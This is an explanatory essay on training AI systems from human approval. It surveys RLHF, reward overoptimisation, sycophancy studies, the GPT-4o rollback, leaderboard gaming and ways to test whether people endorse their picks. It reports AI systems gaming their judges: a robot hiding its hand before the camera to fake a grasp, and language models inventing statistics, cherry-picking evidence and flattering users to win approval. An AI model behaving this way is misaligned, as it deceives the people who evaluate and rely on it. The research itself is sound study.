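Much approval-based training follows a method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. They used it to train AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. They cited Picbreeder's creators among the earlier researchers who had optimised for human preferences.

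An untrained robot moves at random. A program cuts clips of one or two seconds from its behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says she can't compare them, in which case the program ignores the pair. A reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip, and the sum of these rewards is the clip's score. The pairwise formula given earlier converts the difference between two clips' scores into a predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. The penalty for each comparison is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave clip A a 73% chance, the penalty is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when she picks B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty.

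Reinforcement learning then changes the robot's controller so that it earns more predicted reward. All these steps run at the same time. New behaviour supplies new clips, and people's answers keep the reward model up to date.

Here a click only adjusts the reward model, whereas in interactive evolution it chooses a parent. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did. OpenAI's blog post on the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made these comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours.

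Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability that a person chooses the higher-scoring candidate therefore never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in scores. This assumption accounts for lapses of attention, but not for a candidate that misleads every judge in the same direction.

The team came across such a candidate, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges approved, the reward model learned to predict their approval, and training reinforced the trick. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They could do this because they had noticed the trick and knew what information the judges lacked.

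### Wrong answers that people approve

This process can fail when the reward model mispredicts what people would pick, or when people pick something wrong.

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect of errors in predicting a judge's preferences. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one the smaller model scored highest, the gain in the large model's score roughly followed the curve d(α − βd). Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the language model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because the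 judge was a model, the experiment could not test whether the same optimisation produces answers that fool people.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for approval-based training with a reward model. They chose two tasks in which the correct answer could be established independently. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

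For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people who had judged similar arguments with no time limit. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. In a small pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

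They then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes for each question, and the students had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
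|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The answers became hardly any more correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss between the two answers. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so RLHF made wrong answers to the same problems more convincing.

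Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. A few gullible evaluators could not have produced the result, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after RLHF. The evaluators had not stopped trying either, since on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before. The fault lay in what the training rewarded. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

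On the questions, the models trained with RLHF misled people by inventing statistics, picking out convenient fragments of the passage, and arguing more consistently for wrong answers. Before RLHF, a model would sometimes start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed the error. The programs became harder to read after RLHF, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF version passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

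The programming result is less surprising because the researchers had built the evaluators' shortcut into the reward. The question results are harder to dismiss, especially the first row, where the reward model learned from people who had as much time as they wanted, yet this did not protect the search that optimised that model. However, the experiment used small models from 2023, and the evaluators might have caught more errors if they had been given more than three minutes to check a passage of several thousand words.

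### Whether people's picks teach flattery

An AI system is sycophantic when it tells people what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that five AI assistants did this consistently, and traced it partly to the data used in approval-based training. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Their account became the standard explanation, but two studies from 2026 suggest it is incomplete.

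In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. The first, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, records which answers paid workers chose as more helpful. The second consists of Chatbot Arena votes, and the third, Community Alignment, contains comparisons from people in five countries. The researchers used an AI grader to rate how agreeable each answer was. In a test on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of human raters about 92% of the time.

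| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Agreement isn't always sycophantic, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. They conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people teach AI systems to flatter.

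A weak preference in the data can become a strong tendency in the trained system. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In the pairwise formula, that corresponds to a lead of only 0.36 in score. But a program that keeps the higher-scoring of two otherwise equal answers will keep the agreeable one every time. If the reward model's scores don't reflect whether the user is right, it may also reward agreement when people would have wanted a correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

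Whom the operator asks also matters. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Arena voters may pick the answer they like, whereas Community Alignment, which was designed to collect diverse values, may encourage people to consider what makes a good answer.

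In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues studied when sycophancy appears during training. Developers first train a language model to predict ordinary text, then to imitate good answers, and then to produce answers that people or other judges prefer. The researchers tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy after each stage. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed users' opinions, or avoided challenging how users saw themselves.

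After the imitation stage, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training increased the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues infer that developers' choice of training text and example answers matters more than people's preferences.

This is good evidence about these three models, but it does not rule out the problem in approval-based training generally. Their developers used methods that learn directly from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas Wen and colleagues' models went through a long search against a reward model. The example answers may also reflect earlier people's choices, since developers often take them from models that have already been through approval-based training. In that case, removing human votes from the last stage would leave much of the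 flattery in place.

Scores on sycophancy tests also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work in which phrasing a user's claim as a question rather than an assertion substantially changed the measured sycophancy. Researchers usually grade the answers automatically, often without checking whether people would call the same answers sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update

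In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

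The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May and went into more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

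OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether that was enough reason to hold back an update that users seemed to like. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

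The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measures resemble the signal that OpenAI had just added to training, so an answer that earned approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test. The testers' unease was more valuable because they had spent a long time with the model and were comparing it with written principles for how it should behave.

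How much the thumbs data contributed is still uncertain. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also noted that the data are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### How people rate flattery and what it does to them

OpenAI's users knew they were talking to an AI system and could have discounted its praise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people discount such praise when they ask for advice about a conflict. They first checked 11 leading models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

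The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined they were the person in the wrong in one of these Reddit disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

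Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering system more and were about 13% more willing to use it again in both the imagined disputes and the live chat. But the flattery made them surer that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the two imagined disputes and by 25% in the live chat. Their willingness to apologise or make amends fell by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

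The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery misleads people, because a large group of outsiders had already judged them. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. The replies either approved or disapproved, so part of the difference in ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, and these might fade within a week.

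Even so, the results make it hard to know whether people endorse their picks. The footbridge residents could change their minds after reading the engineer's report because the picture had not affected how they read it. But a person who has just been told she was right to shout at her sister will probably stand by both the shouting and her high rating of the advice. Some participants described the flattering system as "objective" or "fair", so they may well have believed they had already heard a second opinion.

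Telling people where the advice came from did not change how much it influenced them, although they trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they believed it came from an AI system than when they believed a person had written it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for labels that warn users about sycophancy.

But people don't always reward more flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. Almost 400 participants each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to improve emails.

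On a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. But participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary version. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one on any of these ratings. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. Because the discussions were about contested opinions, such as whether to adopt a four-day week, participants had little chance to benefit from the accurate version's main strength, its resistance to pressure to accept wrong answers.

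In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged AI replies about personal and work conflicts, from critical replies to extremely flattering ones. Their trust in the AI and their opinion of its competence generally rose as replies went from critical to neutral or affirming, then fell once the flattery became obvious. A search that selects on such ratings would remove only the flattery people notice.

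### Rankings by public vote

Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking of AI models based on visitors' votes. Developers advertise their models with this ranking, so they have a reason to produce answers that win votes as well as answers that are right. Wen and colleagues warn that votes from untrained, anonymous visitors who spend perhaps a minute on a comparison can give a false impression of progress.

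In 2024, the site's operators introduced "style control". They added terms to the pairwise formula for features such as an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type, then estimated each model's strength with these held constant. Some models dropped several places and others rose, which shows that style had been winning votes. The adjustment is useful, but it can only remove the effects of features that somebody has thought to measure. Flattery, such as telling the reader that she has raised an excellent point, is much harder to count than headings. Length is also sometimes a merit, because a longer answer can contain something the shorter one left out.

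In April 2025, a chatty experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when the operators later added it. The two versions had much the same underlying abilities, so the gap mostly shows how far a developer can raise a model's rank by tuning it for conversation.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Choosing the best of many noisy scores is misleading even when no version flatters anyone. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would, on average, exceed their true level by about two standard deviations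 of the noise.

### Candidates that argue for themselves

An answer can also win by persuading its judge. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human persuaders, who included professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. Over four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems did better even against persuaders who chose their own topics, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn a £1,000 bonus.

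The experts then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments, but they still lost. They drew level only when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length. This suggests that its advantage came from how much information it could produce quickly.

A judge who is given many claims quickly has the same difficulty as Wen and colleagues' evaluators had with a long passage, because she takes longer to check each claim than the system takes to write it. If the claims are true, it may be right for her to be persuaded. But in an earlier study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in the UK, published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. One of these methods used a reward model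 to choose the reply most likely to persuade from several candidates. This was a search steered by people's reactions, and it shows that such a search can lose accuracy when accuracy isn't part of the score.

These participants were forming opinions on political issues and similar topics, not choosing which AI answers should shape the next round of training, so the experiments don't measure how often persuasion distorts ratings. They do show that a judge who asks a candidate to explain itself isn't getting neutral evidence.

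### Why approval training also makes systems more useful

Training on approval can produce more than flattery and persuasion, which helps explain why developers keep using it. Christiano and colleagues had good evidence that it can teach real skills. Their systems never saw the score of an Atari game or the official reward for a robotics task. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, and with 5,500 comparisons, the systems learned substantially on most of the games. The scores did not depend on the judges' approval, so the systems had improved at the tasks and not just at pleasing the judges.

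OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study found that people preferred the answers of a language model trained on human feedback to those of a model with more than 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This comparison again measures approval, but the models trained on feedback also did better on a separate test of truthfulness.

These successes are compatible with the failures because, as with the footbridges, selecting on appeal helps while there are visible faults to remove, such as a robot that falls over or an answer that ignores the question. It becomes less reliable once the remaining differences are hard to see. Wen and colleagues' models, for example, had already learned to imitate good answers before RLHF began. Christiano and colleagues' one complete failure with human judges fits the same pattern. Their system never got past the first level of the game Qbert,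 possibly because its short clips confused the judges.

Approval-based training is useful, so it makes sense to use it where judges can see what matters. But its usefulness so far doesn't show that more training on the same judgements will keep helping, and researchers have little public evidence of when it stops helping the largest current models.

### Learned stand-ins for human taste

The same questions arise when a program models people's taste to guide an open-ended search, as Ecoffet and colleagues had suggested. In OMNI, which Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune introduced in 2023, a language model predicts which tasks people would find interesting for an agent to learn next. An agent that has learned to collect two logs could go on to collect three, then four, and never run out of tasks that are technically new. The language model has been trained on enough human writing to predict that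 people would find these tasks dull.

Human choices still shape the result, even though nobody has to click on anything. The model's ratings of what is interesting reflect what people have chosen to write about, which favours subjects that make good stories or that many people discuss. If its developer also trained it on human approval, it may rate a task as interesting because that kind of answer pleases people. These tendencies can affect every round of the search even if the agents don't flatter the model.

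The instructions given to an AI judge can also add bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge reward answers that expressed values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They chose 20 values because they were likely to favour sycophancy, and compared a small model trained to emphasise these values with one trained to suppress them. After 1,000 training steps, the first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. When they picked values at random, the effect went in both directions. An operator who tells an automated judge to favour "inspiring" designs could therefore introduce a bias that no human voter has shown.

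Tailoring the judge or the system to one person has a similar drawback. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before her question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. Past conversations had an effect even when they were someone else's. A stand-in tailored to a user's taste in bridges may predict her picks better but be worse at telling her that the bridge she picked sways.

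Quality diversity is a family of search methods that look for many good candidates that differ from one another. Somebody normally has to define in advance which differences count. In quality diversity through human feedback, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023, people instead see three candidates and say which of two is more similar to the third. A model learns from their answers how people perceive differences, and the search uses the model to keep its results varied.

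People don't have to say what they like, so flattery has less influence. But they can only report the differences they notice. Residents comparing renderings of footbridges would probably sort them by outline and colour, and the search would return a wide variety of arches, cables and curves. If two bridges looked alike but only one swayed, the model would treat them as near-duplicates, and the search might discard the steady one.

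## Testing whether the selected items are endorsed

An operator can't tell from a search's log whether the search discarded the steady bridge, because the log records only quick picks. To find out, she has to show people the same candidates again under better conditions.

### The test, step by step

1. Draw picks at random from the log. Pair each one with a candidate that the same person saw on the same screen and passed over. A reject from another screen won't do, because a pick from round 30 may beat a reject from round 2 merely by having 28 more rounds of selection behind it. Analyse early and late rounds separately, since a search that helped at first can later do harm.
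2. Hide which candidate was the pick. Show both at the same size and in random order, without vote counts or labels such as "popular". (Milli and colleagues likewise mixed Twitter's selected tweets with recent ones.)
3. Give the judges the facts and the thinking time that the operator fixed in advance, with the facts in the same form for both candidates. For the footbridge, they would include figures for sway and upkeep.
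4. Ask which of the two they would keep if they had to keep one, and then whether they would want it at all. The better of two bad bridges is still a bad bridge. Allow "no difference" as an answer.
5. Ask again after a delay, with the first verdicts hidden and each pair in reverse order.
6. Compare the verdicts with what people go on to do, such as whether the wallpaper is still up a year later.

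The judges should include the people who made the picks, because endorsing a choice means standing by one you made yourself. Other people's judgments can show whether a candidate has wider value, but tastes may differ sharply. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven researchers in quantum algorithms compared pairs of research proposals. Some had opposite preferences about the same pair, for instance because one cared more about novelty and another about how widely an idea applies.

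The operator also needs to know whether the judges are paying attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale. As checks, the researchers repeated some pairs in reverse order after a long delay and included some pairs of identical answers. No repeated rating moved by more than one point. Different people agreed with one another much less, scoring 0.373 for overall similarity on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Identical pairs would be a good check in an endorsement test too, since a judge who strongly prefers one copy to the other isn't paying attention.

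### Random picks and repeated picks

Even if judges endorse most of the picks, bad copying may have undone what selection achieved. The operator therefore also needs a search with random picks, like the coin-toss run in µTunes, that starts from the same first screen and runs for the same number of rounds. Judges with full information then compare the final candidates of the two searches, without knowing which search produced which candidate. If they prefer the steered search's bridges in 80% of pairs, the picks probably added something people value. If the figure is near 50%, the picks made no overall difference that the judges care about.

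She needs several runs of each kind, whereas µTunes had only one. Random picking is also a weak baseline. A search that only removed bridges with missing decks would easily outperform it, even if the remaining bridges swayed more each evening.

People also judge inconsistently, so some verdicts will differ from the original picks even if nobody has reflected on anything. This inconsistency sets a noise ceiling, the highest agreement with the picks that anyone could expect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small measurement of it for AI answers. Participants compared two answers to a question of their own, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of these comparisons with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 51, or 68.0%. When they had first called an answer "much better",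 they repeated the choice 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". That difference makes sense, but in a sample this small it could easily be due to chance.

We can use a simple model to turn the repeat rate into a ceiling on how accurately anyone can predict the recorded choices. Suppose each person has a usual preference in every pair and independently reports it with probability q each time. Two reports match if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is 0.8, the repeat rate is 0.68, and someone who knew everyone's usual preferences would still disagree with one recorded choice in five.

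The reward model in the same paper predicted people's clear preferences 72.8% of the time. This sounds mediocre until we notice that people repeated their own clear preferences only 73.9% of the time. (The model still had room to improve, because the same calculation puts its ceiling at about 85%.)

The repeat has to use the same kind of comparison as the considered test, or the operator cannot compare their results. Someone choosing at random would match the first pick one time in 16 on the full screen, but one time in two when shown a pair. Repeats also add work, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that they can make judges careless or tired. Repeating a random subset of pairs is usually enough. The operator can also look for judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which reveals inconsistency without any repeats.

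### A worked case

Suppose the town samples 400 clicks from its month of footbridge screens, each by a different resident. A week later, every resident sees the design they clicked next to one they passed over. A random half choose as quickly as before and pick the same design 75% of the time. The other half, who have had the engineer's figures all week, prefer the design they clicked in 120 of 200 pairs, or 60%. For simplicity, nobody answers "no difference".

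The 95% interval for the considered group is 60% plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 53% to 67%. This excludes 50%, so the clicks contain some information about what residents prefer on reflection. The difference between the groups is 15 points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 24. Because assignment was random and both groups waited a week, forgetting should affect them equally. The difference is most likely due to the figures and the time to think about them, which reduced the clicked design's margin above 50% from 25 points to 10.

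Considered verdicts could also be noisier than quick ones if the engineer's report confused people. For random answers alone to lower 75% to 60%, three in five of the considered verdicts would have to be coin tosses. Residents would then repeat their considered verdicts at most 70% of the time if asked again. If they repeat them 85% of the time, noise alone wouldn't explain the drop.

People answering at random would have "endorsed" half of their clicks, so it would be wrong to report that residents endorse 60% of theirs. The result also doesn't identify which clicks were sound, and a resident can prefer a design to one reject without wanting it built. If residents said in 80 of the 120 pairs that they wouldn't want the design they preferred, only 40 of the 200 clicks led to a bridge that the resident both preferred and wanted. To learn whether the figures or the week of thinking changed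 people's minds, the town would need a third group with a week to think but no figures.

The right benchmark depends on who the judges are. If the 60% had come from people who had never used the search, the 75% would be the wrong benchmark, because their tastes differ from the clickers'. The town would need to know how often people other than the clickers agree with the clicks when they choose quickly. If that figure were 62%, the engineer's figures would have made hardly any difference.

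The interval would also be wider if a few judges supplied all the verdicts. If ten judges gave 20 verdicts each, and verdicts by the same judge had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would run from about 48% to 72% and no longer exclude the 50% expected by chance.

### Signs of attraction without endorsement

The most direct sign that people don't endorse their choices is that they reverse them when they learn what the screen had hidden. *RLHS* (2025) measured this with AI shopping advice. Participants received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about products whose features they could not see. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

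| What the chatbot learned from | Rating before the outcome | Rating after | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings given after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before learning the outcome, so an operator who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, participants' immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase served them. The participants were real people, but the ratings used in training came from an AI judge. The experiment is a favourable case for disclosure because participants had an assigned requirement that a product either met or didn't.

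The operator needs to be careful about what to disclose. In *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), a study of people preparing and analysing data, those who thought their guidance came from an AI reported a median regret of 5.0 at having relied on it, compared with 2.0 for those who thought it came from an expert or a group of analysts and 3.5 when the guidance had no named source. If the engineer's report also mentions that a computer designed one of the bridges, some reversals may be reactions to that fact.

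A rapid fall in ratings is a weaker sign. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for example by simulating emotion. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Slightly more than half of the change came from higher ratings for the distant versions, and the rest from lower ratings for the relationship-seeking ones. A delayed test therefore has to track ratings of the rejected candidates as well as the selected ones.

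Ratings can also change because people have used something for longer. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. The researchers could separate the two effects because one group used a chatbot that wasn't personalised.

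Ratings can fall over time even if the first ones were right. A joke is less funny the tenth time, even if it deserved a laugh the first time. Falling ratings matter most when the candidate is meant for long-term use, like wallpaper or a daily assistant.

Picks that follow surface features are also suspicious. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), people who voted on AI answers judged an answer more harshly when it appeared all at once than when the same answer appeared gradually, so the difference can't have come from the quality of the text. To check for such effects, an operator can measure features such as brightness or outline and see how well they predict the quick picks and the considered verdicts. If the brighter bridge wins 70% of the quick comparisons but only 50% of the considered ones, people were responding to brightness and don't endorse it as a reason. If brightness predicts both equally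 well, they may like bright bridges, which is a good reason to choose one for wallpaper.

### What regret misses

Asking people what they regret can help to locate a problem without rerunning the choices. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) combined repeated surveys, interviews and 34,000 phone screenshots. Participants regretted their phone use most when they had no particular goal. On social media, they regretted algorithmically generated content and comment threads more than messaging people or searching for information. These are associations, and a bad mood may lead people both to browse aimlessly and to regret more of what they do. But they suggest that an operator should begin by testing the picks people made while browsing without a goal.

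A lack of regret is much harder to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to study 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Some users had sent personal messages drafted by the assistant and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Others had acted on false beliefs that the assistant had confirmed, in some cases by ending relationships or moving home. Most of this second group kept their beliefs and expressed no regret. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they may have missed regret that came later. Still, a survey of regret would have counted these users as satisfied, so a test of endorsement has to give people the facts they lack before asking whether they endorse an item.

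Continued use has a similar weakness. In the chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt increasingly sad about ending their conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, yet four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, followed up 2,302 people two to three weeks after a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. About 76% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. They were no better off in the long run than a control group who had chatted about hobbies. People who follow advice have clearly taken it seriously, but researchers still need to measure whether it helped them.

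### Theorems and their later use

Gangloff's study of theorems compares selection with later use on a much larger scale. Later use includes how many later proofs rely on a theorem and how many branches of mathematics those proofs come from. Gangloff measured how well different kinds of information predict which theorems in Mathlib people singled out. His measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a score ranks a theorem people singled out above one they didn't. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, so the measure resembles the percentage of pairs in the footbridge test.

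| Who singled the theorem out | Features of statement and proof | Later use | Change when later use is added to the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors listing main results | 0.783 | 0.581 | 0.000 |
| Curators of lists | 0.833 | 0.630 | +0.003 |
| The community, by naming it | 0.830 | 0.634 | −0.001 |

Theorems that people singled out are used somewhat more than others. But once we account for the content of the statement and proof, later use does not help predict which theorems people chose.

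One reading is that mathematicians have a taste for certain theorems, such as those whose proofs are long relative to their statements and draw on several subfields. Gangloff has some evidence that such taste exists. In a separate collection of about 20,000 research papers, he split each author's work in half and estimated from each half how the author's preferences differed from the shared ones. The two estimates agreed four to six times better than estimates from random sets of papers in the same field. But these individual differences are small compared with the preferences authors share, which could reflect taste or training.

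The result doesn't rule out foresight. A mathematician might use the same features of a proof as the model to correctly foresee that a theorem will be useful, in which case adding later use to those features wouldn't improve the model's predictions. Better evidence for foresight is that authors' own choices, mainly which results to state in the introduction, predict which results later papers cite, with an AUROC of 0.625. But readers see the introduction first, so some results may get cited because the author put them there, much as songs in Music Lab gained downloads when their download counts were displayed.

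Convention is the hardest explanation to exclude. Weights fitted on Mathlib predict which theorems in Metamath, another library of formal proofs, belong to a well-known list of 100 theorems, and do so almost as well as weights fitted on Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). However, that list also helps define selection in Mathlib, so the test is not fully independent. The Mathlib weights also predict which results in a third library, HOL Light, are named after a person, and do so better than HOL Light's own weights (0.749 against 0.715). This could still reflect convention, because mathematicians everywhere learn many of the same names.

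I think the figures are evidence against the simple explanation that mathematicians single out the theorems that later proofs will need. They don't separate taste from convention. They also give little evidence about whether the theorems deserved selection, because use in later proofs is a poor measure of value for a theorem that is an end in itself. Later use is a better measure for definitions, which mathematicians write in order to use, and it predicted their selection better than the features did (0.677 against 0.609).

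Nobody in the study gave a second, considered verdict, so the study can't show endorsement either. Gangloff suggests adding expert ratings of matched pairs of results, which would come close to the test described here. The hard part would be keeping the experts from knowing which results had been picked, because any expert would recognise a famous theorem.

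## Giving considered judgement a part in the selection

An operator who finds that people don't endorse many of their picks can change how the search uses those picks. She can let quick picks guide the search and ask for slower verdicts on the results, or ask only after people have seen the consequences. She can also have someone argue against each candidate, or combine several people's verdicts. The times below are for ten finalists, with five minutes for each verdict and eleven for each debate.

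| Change | Fault it corrects | Each judge's time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow verdicts on finalists only | Hasty picks | 50 minutes | No finalist is good, or a candidate does harm earlier |
| Verdicts after the outcome | False expectations | 50 minutes, plus simulating or waiting for the outcome | The simulation omits what matters |
| Debate | One-sided information | 1 hour 50 minutes | The better arguer wins |
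| Voting | One person's mistakes | 50 minutes | Most judges make the same mistake |

### Quick picks for exploring, slow verdicts for keeping

Suppose a resident works through 20 screens of 15 footbridges, or 300 candidates. Spending five minutes on each would take her 25 hours. If she instead spends two seconds on each and then five minutes on each of ten finalists, she needs 10 minutes for the screens and 50 for the finalists, an hour in total.

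Quick picks are good enough for exploring because nobody can tell at the time which candidates will have good descendants. Most of Picbreeder's top-rated images did not have a top-rated parent. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Stanley, one of the site's creators, found a car by accident when he was breeding from an alien face and noticed that its eyes now looked like wheels.

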